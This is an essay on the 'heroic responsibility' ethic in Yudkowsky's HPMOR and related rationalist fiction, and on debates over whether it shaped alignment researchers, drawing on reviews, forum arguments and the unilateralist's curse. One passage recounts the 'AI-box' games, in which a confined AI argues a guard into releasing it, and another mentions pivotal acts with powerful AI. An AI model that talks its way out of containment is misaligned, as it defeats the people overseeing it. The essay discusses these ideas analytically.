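# Heroic responsibility in rationalist fiction and its influence on who works on AI alignment

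## The stories and the idea of heroic responsibility

*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) is a fan-fiction novel that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, published in instalments between 2010 and 2015. Its Harry is a child scientist who tries to work out the laws of magic by experiment. Well into the book, he describes what he calls heroic responsibility, the attitude that you are responsible for how things turn out even after you have done your assigned part or told the person in charge. Yudkowsky had by then spent a decade arguing that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and he used the novel to lead readers towards that problem and the organisations working on it. Some of those readers went on to work in the field. People inside and outside the field still dispute how much the book had to do with that and whether its influence was good.

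### The people around the book

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Its researchers worry that a system can meet the literal objective it was trained on while doing something nobody wanted, and that a sufficiently capable system might do this in a way nobody could later correct. Some of them work on agent foundations, which uses mathematics and philosophy to study idealised reasoning agents, mostly without experiments on AI models. Empirical alignment researchers test methods on trained models, usually in teams.

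The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, was for many years the main home of the theoretical kind. In 2009 he launched LessWrong, a community blog about improving one's reasoning. Its core texts are the Sequences, several hundred essays he wrote mostly over the preceding three years. The people who gathered around the site and its offshoots are known as the rationalist community. In 2012 some of them set up the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which taught reasoning techniques in multi-day workshops and ran some recruitment programmes with MIRI.

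Effective altruism is separate from the rationalist community but shares many of its members. Effective altruists use evidence and argument to choose how to do the most good. Many of them decided to work on reducing the risk from AI, which made the movement a second large source of alignment researchers. The overlap makes it hard to trace a career to a single book, since the same person could easily have read HPMOR, attended a CFAR workshop and joined an effective altruism group within a year.

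### The novel and its author's notes

The first chapters of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* appeared on FanFiction.net on 28 February 2010. The story's entry on Fanlore, a fan-maintained wiki, lists the finished work at about 660,000 words in 122 chapters. Yudkowsky wrote 365,000 words in the first nine months, then slowed down badly. The last chapter came out on 14 March 2015, Pi Day, as readers noted in LessWrong's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion thread* (2015).

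In this version, Harry's aunt Petunia has married an Oxford professor of biochemistry, and they have raised Harry among books. At Hogwarts he joins Ravenclaw with Hermione Granger, runs experiments on spells, tries to convert Draco Malfoy to science, and takes Professor Quirrell, who may be evil, as his mentor. Hermione dies, and Harry refuses to accept her death as final. The headmaster, Dumbledore, turns out to have staked the world's future on Harry because of prophecies. By the end Hermione is alive again, and she and Harry are planning to destroy the wizard prison Azkaban and make everyone immortal.

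Yudkowsky called the book a rationalist story, by which he meant that its plot is consistent, its clues are honest, and a reader who reasons well can solve the mysteries before the characters do. "Your job is to outwit the universe, not the author," he told readers in HPMOR's *Author's Notes, Ch. 81*. "Rationalist fiction" now refers to stories of this type from LessWrong and the communities around it, in which characters succeed or fail by explicit reasoning.

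Yudkowsky also used the author's notes he published with the chapters to recruit people and raise money. On HPMOR's *More Info* page, he advised readers who wanted to know what Harry knows to read the Sequences. In early 2012 he told readers that he was helping to launch a "Center for Modern Rationality", which became CFAR, and asked them to apply as curriculum developers, teachers, executive assistants and a programmer. He also wanted test subjects for its exercises, preferably people who had not read the Sequences. He promised a new chapter every two days until he ran out if someone gave $1.6 million or more. Smaller gifts also counted toward faster updates. According to Fanlore, when a reader wanted to give $10,000 to the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky asked for the donor's name so that he could work out how close the fund was to the threshold.

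The notes from 2013 show Yudkowsky's recruiting at its most deliberate. In HPMOR's *Author's Note Ch. 97*, he wrote that MIRI occasionally gave him several weeks of paid leave to work on the novel. He advertised CFAR workshops in the San Francisco Bay Area and New York. He also announced that "certain parties" were giving away paperbacks of the first seventeen chapters in places where exceptionally talented young people might find them, including Stuyvesant High School in New York, the MIT campus and Facebook's offices. He asked International Mathematical Olympiad contestants for testimonials. Some Harry Potter fans resented this. One critic quoted by Fanlore saw the story as a thinly veiled commercial for the author's blog and institute.

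### Chapter 75

The phrase "heroic responsibility", which names the book's most quoted moral idea, comes from a run of chapters called "Self-Actualization", in which Hermione founds a society of girls who want to be heroines and go looking for school bullies to fight. In the notes to chapter 79, Yudkowsky later described the whole run as preparation for a single shocking line at the end of chapter 78, and as a diversion he should have avoided, though he said he liked it.

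In chapter 75 Harry and Hermione argue about how to protect the girls from bullies, who have beaten up one of them, Hannah. Hermione says that in his place she would have done the responsible thing by telling Professor McGonagall, the deputy headmistress, and letting her deal with it. Harry replies that there is another sort of responsibility, in which "whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault". He says that telling McGonagall does not make her responsible, and that neither school rules nor having tried your best is an excuse. He tells Hermione that thinking the job ends with the report means thinking Hannah's injuries are acceptable so long as they are no longer your fault. LessWrong's *heroic responsibility* entry summarizes the speech as a duty to get the job done no matter what, which includes not shifting any responsibility for finishing it on to others.

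Three ideas travel together here, and it is possible to hold one without the others.

Harry judges conduct by whether the girls end up safe. This is consequentialism, the view that results determine what one ought to do. The word "fault" in his speech can mean blame for the past or a commitment about the future, and Yudkowsky seems to have preferred the second meaning. In the HPMOR Podcast's *(75) Production Notes* (2012), Eneasz Brodski, who narrated the audio version, notes that Yudkowsky had endorsed the replies in a Reddit thread about the chapter. Brodski borrows from one of them, saying that responsibility "refers to what you are willing to do about it". A person who reads "always your fault" as blame will feel guilty about things she could never have affected, but reading it as a commitment will lead her to look for the next thing to try.

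Harry rules out handing over the responsibility, but not the task. A pupil who tells McGonagall about bullying, watches to see whether it stops, and goes over her head if it doesn't would meet Harry's standard in full. That pupil would probably do better than Harry, since a deputy headmistress has powers over bullies that a first-year lacks. Yet few people would take this plan from the speech on first hearing, and the scene around it discourages delegation. Harry himself barely considers it because he has grown used to thinking of adults as useless, and the plot has given him grounds, since the teachers keep being taken by surprise.

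Heroic responsibility depends on the belief that one person can change the result, though Harry never argues for it. Telling someone to get the job done whatever happens is good advice only if they can do it. In the novel the question doesn't arise, because the prophecies make the world's future depend on Harry. Outside fiction, whether one person can change the result is a factual matter that varies from case to case. A donor to a tiny charity may well be decisive, while a voter in a national election almost never is.

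In his notes of August 2013, Yudkowsky gave evidence for one such situation. MIRI was a day from the end of a fundraising drive and had claimed $150,063 of a $200,000 matching grant. Only 280 people had given it money in the previous year, and about 3,000 had ever done so. One man had become its eighteenth-largest donor ever by sending $200 a month. "Please do not assume that other people are taking care of this," Yudkowsky wrote, and "act heroically!" The appeal contains all three ideas, and the figures support the one Harry doesn't argue for. One more person made a large difference in a field that small, but the reasoning is weaker now that the field has grown.

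### Two earlier essays

Readers of the Sequences had already met these ideas. "Lonely Dissent" (2007) starts from the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people gave plainly wrong answers about the lengths of lines after hearing everyone else in the room do so. With a single ally, most of them stopped conforming. Yudkowsky argues that joining a rebellion is therefore easy but starting one is hard, and that the two feel quite different. He compares joining one to going to school dressed in black as a teenager, and starting one to going in a clown suit. His example is cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later, which he thinks people avoid more from fear of seeming strange than from any calculation.

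The essay is relevant to the distrust of others in Harry's speech, though it is about belief and Harry is talking about action. It ends with a caution that people tend to forget when they cite it. Yudkowsky warns that readers who would happily wear the clown suit, among whom he counts himself, should not be proud of that, because they have the opposite bias and must make an effort not to dissent too easily.

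"Shut Up and Do the Impossible!" (2008) is closer to chapter 75. It criticizes people who aim only to have tried, so that failure will be forgivable. By "impossible" Yudkowsky means a problem that one can see no way to solve, rather than one proved insoluble, and he had in mind the problem now called alignment. His small-scale example was his "AI-box" games, in which he played an AI confined to a computer and another person played the guard who could let it out. They talked by text, and the guard had resolved beforehand not to yield. Yudkowsky won the first two games. He then played three more for larger stakes, won one, lost two, and stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. He never published the transcripts, so outsiders cannot tell what the wins demonstrate. The essay clearly states the ethos that trying your best is no excuse, three years before Harry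 says so to Hermione, but it also includes the two losses and the reason he gave for quitting.

### Heroes who are not alone

Even HPMOR is only partly a story about one clever person against the world. In *Chapter 71*, the girls of Hermione's society plan together, but they cannot find any bullies and would lose if they did. In *Chapter 91*, after Hermione's death, Severus Snape, the Potions Master, admits to Harry that he had been leaving notes under her pillow to tell her where the fights would be. The girls' apparent initiative had depended on an adult's hidden help. In the same conversation, Snape offers himself as a warning of where Harry will end up if he takes the blame for her death.

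In Gretta's interview *HPMOR: The (Probably) Untold Lore* (2025), ten years after finishing the book, Yudkowsky describes Harry as himself at eighteen with "all the brakes taken off", and considers the missing brakes a flaw. He says Hermione was consciously performing the role of hero when she founded the society. He sees her actual heroism in a moment when, acting alone, she runs into bullying and stops it almost without thinking.

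"Three Worlds Collide", a novella Yudkowsky published in 2009, has no single hero for most of its length. A human starship meets two alien species. One eats most of its own conscious children as a matter of morality, and the other wants to abolish all suffering and to alter humanity to that end. The ship's officers debate what to do, each speaking from a defined post. Yudkowsky then paused the story and asked readers to find a better way out, warning that they would otherwise get a sad ending. In the ending readers had to work for, the ship's Confessor, whose job is to guard the crew's sanity and who must never command, breaks the rules of his post. He stuns the captain and leads the remaining officers in blowing up an inhabited star system to cut the aliens off from the rest of humanity.

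Yudkowsky tried a milder version of the puzzle in HPMOR before chapter 81, and he wrote in his notes that he was amazed that readers had collectively found almost every element of Harry's solution. He ran the serious version in 2015, shortly before the end of the story, and readers online again worked out together what Harry works out alone.

"Project Lawful", which Yudkowsky began in 2021 with a co-author who writes as lintamande, goes furthest towards making an institution the hero. Its protagonist, Keltham, dies in a plane crash in a world called dath ilan and wakes in a fantasy kingdom whose rulers serve the god of Hell. They deceive him and build a state research project around his lectures on probability and decision theory. Keltham is cut off from his home civilisation but still judges everything by its standards. People there coordinate well, trust their specialists for good reason,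 and have restrained the development of computers while a large secret organisation works on alignment. Because Yudkowsky gave the problem to an institution when he imagined a society that handled it sensibly, heroic responsibility looks like an ethic for places that lack such an institution.

Other stories deal with AI more directly than HPMOR does. Fanlore's list of stories from the same period includes "Friendship Is Optimal" (2012), by the pseudonymous Iceman, about a game company's AI whose only drive is to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies". In Alexander Wales's "Branches on the Tree of Time" (2013), a time traveller helps Sarah Connor, the heroine of the *Terminator* films, rewrite the faulty goals of the machine that would otherwise destroy humanity. Readers who finished HPMOR had learned a good deal about cognitive biases but rather little about alignment,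 unless they had followed the links.

### Selection, formation and the direction of research

People who argue about the influence of these stories often slide between claims that call for different evidence.

One possibility is that the stories had a selection effect, meaning that their readers already differed from other people before they read them. For example, a student who is already solitary, mathematical and impatient with authority might enjoy HPMOR for that reason, follow a link to LessWrong, and apply to MIRI three years later. The novel would have changed her career but not her character. The 2013 paperback scheme practically guaranteed a selection effect, because it handed out books at Stuyvesant and MIT, where students were already likely to be unusually good at mathematics.

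Another claim is that the stories changed their readers, which is a formation effect. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Anyone else getting the feeling that EY is doing an accelerated wrap up of HPMOR?* wrote that "A transvaluation of values is made through stories, not Sequences." His example was Ayn Rand, who he thought would have remained an unknown crank without her novels. A good test would establish what readers were like beforehand, or compare them with similar people who never read the stories. The existing evidence is mostly recollection. An unofficial wiki's page on *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* reproduces a passage, apparently from the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author keeps meeting MIT students who work on AI safety, credit an advisor in public, and admit in private that "it was the fanfic". That is testimony about why they entered the field, but they may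 have been just as inclined to hold themselves responsible for the world before they read it.

The last claim, that the stories changed which research people did, does not follow from the other two. It requires that readers chose different problems than the people who would otherwise have held their jobs, and that these readers were numerous or senior enough for the difference to be noticeable. Employers and funders also influenced which problems people worked on. Someone who joined MIRI in 2014 would have worked on mathematical theory whatever she thought of Harry, because MIRI was hiring for that work.

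## The case that the stories drew people toward lone heroics

People who think the stories did harm usually argue that they shaped their readers, roughly as follows. A clever, rather isolated teenager reads 660,000 words about Harry, a clever, rather isolated boy, and takes him as a model. Harry works things out by himself and is usually right, while teachers and politicians blunder around him, so she comes to expect institutions in general to blunder too. Ten years later she is an alignment researcher who trusts her own reasoning over her supervisor's, puts off showing drafts to people who might find the mistake, and regards management and maintenance as work for somebody else. Those habits are harmful in alignment because researchers often cannot test an idea on the systems that worry them most, so an error her colleagues don't catch may survive for years.

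Critics have argued in detail about what the novel rewards and what heroic responsibility would do to a team, but they mostly assume that readers copy Harry. The assumption has some basis, since Yudkowsky based Harry on himself at eighteen and somebody paid to get paperbacks to teenagers who might identify with Harry. But people enjoy plenty of characters without imitating them, and Yudkowsky warned readers against imitating these. Fanlore reproduces his notice that "not everything the protagonist does is a lesson in wisdom" and that advice from the darker characters may be dangerous.

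### What the novel rewards

The New Statesman (2025) joked that Harry defeats Voldemort "with facts and logic" after an Oxford professor homeschools him in Enlightenment thought. The pseudonymous blogger su3su2u1 made the same complaint seriously and at length in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality full review*, and gave the book one and a half stars out of five.

Some of the review is about factual errors. In chapter 2, Professor McGonagall levitates Harry's father and then turns into a cat. Harry accepts the levitation calmly but protests that turning into a cat violates conservation of energy and would therefore break quantum mechanics. The reviewer, su3su2u1, points out that the levitation had already violated conservation of energy. Energy is conserved because the laws of physics stay the same over time, and the quantum principle Harry invokes, which keeps probabilities consistent,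 can hold even when energy isn't conserved. In the next chapter, Harry uses the bystander effect to explain why foreign countries didn't help Britain, but the effect is a finding about individuals in crowds and may not apply to governments. The reviewer thinks most of the book's explicit science has similar errors, so a reader who doesn't look things up will absorb dozens of them.

The complaint about method matters more for future researchers. The reviewer su3su2u1 writes that Harry "looks at things, thinks real hard, and knows the answer", and calls this Aristotelian science. Harry runs experiments early on but solves most of his problems by reflection. He grew up without magic, so his sense of what is likely should be almost worthless at Hogwarts, yet his snap conclusions keep turning out right because Yudkowsky decides what is true there. Working scientists have no such help and spend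 much of their time finding out that good ideas were wrong.

su3su2u1 also accuses Yudkowsky of making the wizarding world stupid so that Harry can look clever. In chapter 4, Harry learns that the goblin bank will turn silver into coins for a fee of about 5%. He sees at once that he could buy silver with gold outside the wizarding world, have it minted, change the silver coins for gold ones and finish with more gold than he started with. J. K. Rowling never specified any of this, so the foolish exchange rate is Yudkowsky's own invention. The same goes for the courts, where politicians decide guilt. Harry privately sorts people into real people and NPCs, the background characters that a computer controls in a game. He dismisses Ron Weasley as useless. The reviewer's conclusion is that intelligence is the only trait that counts in the book, and that characters use it mainly to manipulate one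 another.

Anyone can check these points against the text, and they are the best-supported part of the critics' case, but the same review also contains evidence against it. su3su2u1 finds Harry oddly passive. He drops his research into magic, drifts through Quirrell's war games, and makes no progress towards ending death after Hermione dies. Voldemort brings her back. Near the end, a vow not to destroy the world stops Harry from opening up magical secrets as he wants to. A reader who learned only from the plot might well conclude that brilliant boys need to be restrained. The critics have to assume that readers remember Harry's tone better than his results, which is plausible, but nobody has shown it.

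su3su2u1 discusses MIRI in the review because the comments under one chapter were alarming. The reviewer wanted to dissuade readers from giving MIRI money, arguing that in more than a decade it had published fewer peer-reviewed papers than an average physics student does in graduate school. This comparison doesn't show whether the novel supplied MIRI with researchers or taught them to avoid peer review, though a critic could use it to argue that MIRI undervalued outside feedback.

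### Becker and technological salvation

Adam Becker, a scientist turned author, attacks Yudkowsky's outlook in his book *More Everything Forever* (2025). It opens with Yudkowsky's hopes for perfect health and immortality, then turns to the philosophers and futurists who share them. Becker thinks they hold an ideology of technological salvation, in which people need only align the AI and avert the apocalypse, and technology will take care of everything else. In an interview, *More Everything Forever, MORE MORE MORE!*, he discusses mind uploading, space colonies and artificial general intelligence as parts of one vision. He would rather people accepted physical limits, because that forces them to face the political choices the vision lets them avoid.

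The other half of Becker's case concerns money. Dave Karpf's *Book Review* praises him for documenting how such thinkers and technology billionaires support each other. Becker has since written a scathing review in *The Atlantic* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the non-fiction book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI set out the danger of AI. Karpf discussed the book with Becker in *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete* and was no less critical.

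The ideology Becker describes can easily lead to lone heroics. If one technical problem decides the whole future, the few people who can work on it matter more than anyone else, and voters and regulators hardly matter at all. But Becker is criticizing a set of beliefs and the wealth behind them, and his criticism doesn't depend on any researcher having read HPMOR. He helps the critics explain why a hero's self-image might appeal to people in this field, but not show that a novel produced it.

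### An argument about a hospital

The fullest argument about how heroic responsibility affects a workplace took place on LessWrong in 2014, after a hospital nurse posted an essay about it. She had taken Harry's speech to heart and expected to leave nursing because of it, but she was less sure whether the idea would help the competent, caring nurses who stayed.

The nurse quoted a passage by Scott Alexander, a blogger who was then a junior doctor, about how a hospital treats a patient. Alexander sees an odd test result and asks a specialist, who orders a scan without knowing how to perform it. A technician who barely knows why the patient is there produces a number. Another specialist names a drug, a pharmacist who has never met the patient works out the dose, a nurse gives it, and the patient improves. Nobody in the chain understands the whole process. Alexander wrote that part of becoming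 a doctor is giving up delusions of heroism and settling for being a very good gear in a vast machine. The nurse who quoted him predicted that her colleagues would either hear Harry's speech as an insult or believe it and burn out, and she decided not to tell them about it.

Many of the replies were hostile to Harry. One commenter wrote that a patient's health should never depend on somebody choosing to be heroic, and that safety comes from habits and teams. Harry gets away with upsetting his world because he is the hero of a story, and because wizarding Britain is small enough for one person to stand out. Defenders answered that someone who wanted a better hospital would build those habits and teams, since Harry's standard is to do whatever works. They blamed the melodrama on Harry's ego, and one thought that a little more heroic responsibility would correct it.

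That answer saves the definition but makes it harder to apply. If heroic responsibility means using checklists and deferring to others wherever that works best, the nurse cannot use it to decide what to do until she has worked out whether the system in front of her is about to fail. In her own example, she had looked after a very heavy man with failing heart and kidneys, for whom every treatment made something else worse. The doctor wanted to delay a ventilator because it would probably mean months in hospital. She thought the delay wasn't worth the extra days of struggling for breath. She kept hoping for a plan that nobody had thought of and never found one, so taking responsibility for the outcome gave her nothing further to do.

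Another commenter objected that the idea presumes everyone except the hero is unreliable. He preferred subsidiarity, the principle that whoever is best placed to deal with a problem should handle it first, with others supporting her unless she can't manage. His opponents replied that a person who trusted nobody would have to grow her own wheat before eating a slice of bread. They argued that because time is limited, heroic responsibility requires trusting others, and that it forbids only blaming them afterwards instead of saying "I was wrong to trust you this much".

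The two sides came closest to agreeing over a real case. A junior football coach at Penn State University witnessed the sexual abuse of a child, reported it to his superiors, and did little more when not much came of the report. The advocate of subsidiarity agreed that Harry's speech was aimed at people in that position, and withdrew his claim that it was useless. He still thought the coach had failed to recognise that the authorities would fail, rather than lacked a sense of duty, since any decent person feels responsible once he knows they have failed. In his view, people need to learn how organisations go wrong, which a speech about fault doesn't teach.

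Two more criticisms concern shared work. The first is that if everyone is responsible for everything, one nurse's mistake is equally the fault of every colleague who might have caught it, and the hospital can no longer tell whom to retrain. In the second, a software developer described the kind of newcomer who wants to rewrite the project in another programming language, demands tests that already exist, and believes he is the only responsible person on the team. He hasn't noticed that the team's leader spent the weekend correcting thousands of lines of other people's code.

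The nurse recognised the kind of arrogant newcomer the developer described, but didn't think the description fit her. She said she watched experienced nurses to learn how they did things, asked for help constantly and, if anything, had too little confidence. She was the HPMOR reader at the centre of the discussion, and the behaviour she reported is the opposite of what the critics' argument predicts. Her report is weak evidence because she was describing herself, and the developer replied that arrogant newcomers never recognise themselves in the description. But newcomers like the one he described are also familiar in offices where nobody has read the novel. One commenter guessed that 99% of ordinary people who adopted the ethos would quit within a year, but nobody in the discussion had watched a team try it.

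### A hundred people and one problem

Effective altruists have had the same argument about their own movement. In *Taking ethics seriously and enjoying the process*, a talk for organisers of university groups, the speaker called for more heroic responsibility, within firm limits such as non-violence. The limits were a response to FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had been a major source of the movement's money. It collapsed in 2022, and a jury later convicted its founder of fraud.

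One commenter replied that the ethos had a bad record even apart from FTX. A hundred people who each solve 1% of a problem will solve it, but if each tries to solve all of it and manages 0.01%, 99% is left. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a mechanism. People who feel responsible for the whole outcome choose projects that could in principle achieve it, so they pass over management, operations and maintenance, where it is hard to argue that the work could do so. The commenter thought they also fool themselves about long shots, taking a bet because even a 1% chance of success would justify it when the real chance is 0.0001%.

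The speaker answered that apathy does more damage than overreach and is harder to see. The speaker had also never heard of anyone leaving a useful job because it wouldn't solve everything. The critic then narrowed the claim, saying that the wider world might well need more heroic responsibility but that committed effective altruists already had too much. Another participant suspected that the trait depends mostly on genes or early childhood, in which case stories could only attract people who already had it. The critic's impressions were of effective altruists as a whole, so they bear on whether the ethos is harmful but hardly at all on whether people got it from fiction.

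### The unilateralist's curse

The worry about people acting alone has a formal version, which holds even if everyone involved is careful and kind. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas set it out in a 2013 working paper at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, and published the final version in a journal as *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They consider a group in which each person wants only the common good and can alone take a step that would affect all the others. If each follows her own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best for the group. Examples include leaking information about weapons, a single country altering the climate, and releasing rabbits in Australia.

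The mechanism resembles the winner's curse at auctions, which *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) opens with. The winning bidder valued the item more than everyone else did, so she may well have overpaid. Likewise, when anyone can act, the person who does is the one most optimistic about the results, even if nine others are more cautious.

Suppose that ten people could each take a harmful step alone, and that each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it good. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95^10, or about 60%, which leaves a 40% chance that somebody acts. An ethos that makes people a little readier to act has a large effect on this result. If it raises each person's chance of error from 5% to 10%, the chance that somebody acts rises to about 65%.

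If the ten consult one another, the result changes drastically, but how much they gain depends on the rule they adopt, and strict rules also block good ideas. A second step, which might be something like starting a charity for a problem nobody has heard of, could be beneficial but look so odd that each of the ten has only a 30% chance of seeing its merit. The table shows how often each step would happen.

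| Rule | Harmful step | Good but odd step |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act alone | 40% | 97% |
| One other person must agree | 9% | 85% |
| Six of the ten must agree | about 0.0003% | 5% |

Requiring a majority vote almost eliminates the chance of a harmful step, but it also prevents most of the good ones. Requiring one ally removes more than three-quarters of the danger and keeps most of the benefit. The middle row complicates the case for both sides, since it suggests that a would-be hero can answer most of the objection by first persuading one independent person. These rules only count opinions. Ten people who also explained their reasons could do better, because one of them may have noticed something the rest missed.

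The arithmetic depends heavily on the ten people making mistakes independently. People who learned to reason from the same essays and the same novel may well make the same mistake. In the extreme case, where all ten go wrong together, the chance that anyone acts falls from 40% to 5%, but asking one another no longer reduces it, because they all agree. A close community would therefore get less protection from internal debate than its members suppose, and would need to ask people who think differently.

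The curse also applies to fewer activities than critics sometimes imply. It applies to steps that one person can take and others cannot easily undo, such as publishing a dangerous result or founding a company to build powerful AI. The extreme case is a pivotal act, a single large action taken with a powerful AI to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. The activist Holly Elmore has criticised this idea. A researcher who spends three years alone on a mistaken theorem mostly wastes her own time. When ten researchers choose ten different problems for their own reasons, the field may gain, since they are unlikely to all be wrong in the same way. The model therefore supports the complaint about contrarian plans much better than the complaint about solitary theory.

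LessWrong users have since debated the question again with AI companies in mind. One argued that societies use boards, courts and informed consent to limit the damage from people with bad values or biased beliefs, and that heroic responsibility weakens these checks because a hero will ignore a board's decision if the job requires it. Others replied that Yudkowsky has written a great deal about keeping to moral rules when the stakes are high, and doubted that anything like Harry's idea motivated the heads of AI companies. Accounts of personal distress and of violent groups on the fringes of the community have intensified the dispute.

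Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting without the agreement of others who could have acted. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critique of the principle, points out that Bostrom and his co-authors admit history does not clearly favour it. Plenty of valuable things began when somebody ignored the consensus, and a model with one harmful step cannot show how common such cases are.

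Other people's inaction can mean that they have neglected a problem or that they saw a good reason not to act, but heroic responsibility encourages people to see only neglect. In his 2013 appeal for MIRI, Yudkowsky told readers not to assume that others were taking care of the problem, and the donor figures supported his warning. In other cases, capable people have left something alone because they saw what was wrong with it. *Does Somebody Have To*, a speech written for the rationalists' winter gathering, Secular Solstice, asks listeners to check which situation they are in. The speaker would be sad to turn anyone away from heroic responsibility and accepts that sometimes nobody else will act, but asks would-be heroes, "how do you actually know that's true?"

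## The case that the ethos is sound and served the field

Defenders of heroic responsibility think its critics have misread both the novel and the idea. In their view, Harry gets into trouble when he acts alone, and taking responsibility for an outcome includes getting other people to help. They add that nobody would have begun work on alignment if everyone had waited for an employer to ask. The idea could be sound even if defenders are wrong about the novel, so each claim needs its own test.

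### Harry's failures

The break-in at Azkaban is the defenders' best example. Professor Quirrell talks Harry into helping him free Bellatrix Black, one of Voldemort's followers, and the two keep the plan from Dumbledore and McGonagall. During the escape Quirrell aims a killing curse at a guard. Harry blocks it but goes on trusting him. Quirrell is Voldemort, so Harry's boldest act of the year helps the man who killed his parents. Harry had a second opinion of a sort, but it came from Quirrell, who had thought of the plan, so it did not protect against the unilateralist's curse.

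Yudkowsky told Gretta that he had first planned for Harry to make a rocket by magic and escape the prison on it with no other help. He dropped the idea when he realised that it would kill Harry and that Harry would know this. Harry works out carefully how to carry out the break-in but doesn't think carefully about whether he should, and defenders can fairly call this a warning to clever readers. The warning is easy to miss, though. A commenter under the interview complained that the consequences of the break-in are tiny and don't appear until chapter 110, some fifty chapters later.

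Hermione's death does Harry much more harm. In chapter 91 of HPMOR, after a troll has killed her, he sits outside the storeroom where her body lies and works out that he should have asked for help. Somebody with a Time-Turner, a device for travelling a few hours into the past, could have got a message to Professor Flitwick, who would have reached Hermione long before the troll did. Harry also tells his parents that he has used an angry, fearless side of himself to face down adults, and has only now discovered that "it uses up my childhood". In chapter 93, the sight of the other pupils at their tables revolts him, until a voice in his head reminds him how long he himself took to start moving.

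Yet Harry also rightly refuses help in chapter 91. His father wants to take him home at once and speak to some members of Parliament. Harry explains that wizard courts ignore people without magic and that officials could erase his parents' memories of him, and he has Dumbledore remove his parents from the school. He also concludes that a person who can't protect everyone has no business trying "to play at being Batman", the comic-book hero who refuses to kill. After Hermione's death, then, Harry knows whom he could have asked for help and is more willing to kill.

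Harry does kill at the end of the book, when Voldemort and 36 of his armed followers, the Death Eaters, surround him. Yudkowsky had told readers that nobody would come to the rescue. Harry kills the Death Eaters and disables Voldemort. One critic, commenting on the interview, pointed out that Harry had spent the year learning teamwork in mock battles, only to win by himself. The critic also quoted a review by Alexander Wales, who wrote "Branches on the Tree of Time" and thought Harry wins "through brutal murder" rather than by overcoming his flaws. Other commenters answered that Harry acts in self-defence and feels dreadful when he learns that the dead include many of his classmates' parents, such as Draco's father.

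Defenders could make more use of the vow not to destroy the world, which Voldemort forces on Harry just before this. Harry may treat the vow itself as a threat to the world only if a friend he has honestly confided in agrees. He therefore ends the story with a lasting obligation to consult someone else, although his enemy imposed it.

Hermione is a different kind of hero from Harry, with firmer limits. When Yudkowsky was planning how Quirrell would frame her for trying to kill Draco, he found that she would refuse to do anything evil, even if somebody gave her a reason. He had to add the girls' society, which was not in his original outline, to make her arrest plausible. Yudkowsky says that at the end of the book, Harry replaces Dumbledore as the mysterious old wizard and Hermione replaces Harry as the brash young hero. But she is famous for something Harry did, since the wizarding world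 believes that she destroyed Voldemort. In HPMOR Podcast's *(68) Production Notes*, Brodski finds a humbler moral in her story. He thinks she remains a support character but becomes much better at it, so the message is to be the best you can at what you are. That moral would suit the nurse's colleagues, though Yudkowsky seems to have meant something grander.

In the interview, Yudkowsky also explained why the adults at Hogwarts are so little help. Gretta raised a familiar flaw in stories about children, who could usually solve their problems by asking a grown-up. Yudkowsky said that he gave the children a reason to distrust every adult they might have told. Harry sees Dumbledore set fire to a chicken, and McGonagall tells him that she doesn't want to hear anything against Quirrell. Yudkowsky was asking himself how to stop his characters from "being sensible", so he evidently thinks that telling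 a teacher is the sensible thing to do. Few readers of chapter 75 would guess that, because they see a school where telling a teacher rarely works and don't see why he wrote it that way.

Yudkowsky named seven characters, including McGonagall, who each consider themselves the only sane person at Hogwarts, and he added that all seven have considerable justification for it. Without that addition, a reader might conclude that the feeling is common and proves little.

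Readers may also copy a hero whom events prove wrong, and Yudkowsky's experience gives some reason to think so. He had assumed readers would see that Quirrell was Voldemort, but many didn't, and they spent most of the book taking Voldemort's advice as a wise teacher's. He says the main thing HPMOR taught him is that an author is "so much less clear" than he thinks. Another commenter, who recommends the book to people, said many of them find Harry off-putting because he seems right about everything. They give up in the early chapters, where his mistakes don't stand out.

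Readers can also easily come across the speech from chapter 75 on its own. LessWrong's entry on heroic responsibility quotes it and links to two of Yudkowsky's essays, but a visitor would have to read sixteen more chapters of the novel to find Harry outside the storeroom. One admirer planned to catalogue all the book's discussions of duty and heroism, believing that rereading them would make someone a better person. The defenders are right that the novel contains a criticism of its hero, but readers have to get far into the book and pay attention to find it.

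### Owning an outcome

Heroic responsibility could be a good idea even if Harry is bad at it. In a later LessWrong discussion, a commenter defended it to someone who had a very bad experience with it. The commenter distinguished taking responsibility for a problem from causing it, and described the attitude as "I didn't cause this mess but I am going to clean it up." The commenter gave modest examples. When heavy rain in Berkeley threatened the team's property, someone had to step in to prevent serious water damage. When an online reference work on computational complexity was about to disappear, a team member offered to fix it and keep it running. Neither person had caused the problem or had a job that covered it.

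An earlier commenter had made a related distinction between judging yourself and judging other people. This helps with the worry about knowing which nurse to retrain. The hospital can keep using ordinary responsibility, which divides up tasks and failures, while each nurse applies heroic responsibility only to her own choices. The nurse who gave the wrong dose still needs the training, and a colleague who might have noticed can ask herself what she would do next time.

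In the teams the Berkeley commenter had worked in, when someone took responsibility for something, everybody knew that person was trying to make it happen. They would get most of the credit or the shame, and anyone with a question or complaint knew to go to them. None of this requires the responsible person to do the work themselves.

Simple arithmetic shows why such a person is useful. Suppose a researcher at an AI company finds a worrying fault in a model. She tells her team leader, who tells the engineers, who change the model and pass it to the testers, who report to whoever approves the release. If each of these four hand-offs works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all four work is 0.9^4, or about 66%, even though everyone is fairly reliable and most of them could truthfully say they had done their part. Now suppose she follows her report along the chain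 and, without taking over anyone's job, catches half the failures at each step. Each hand-off then works 95% of the time, and the chance that the whole chain fails drops from about 34% to 19%.

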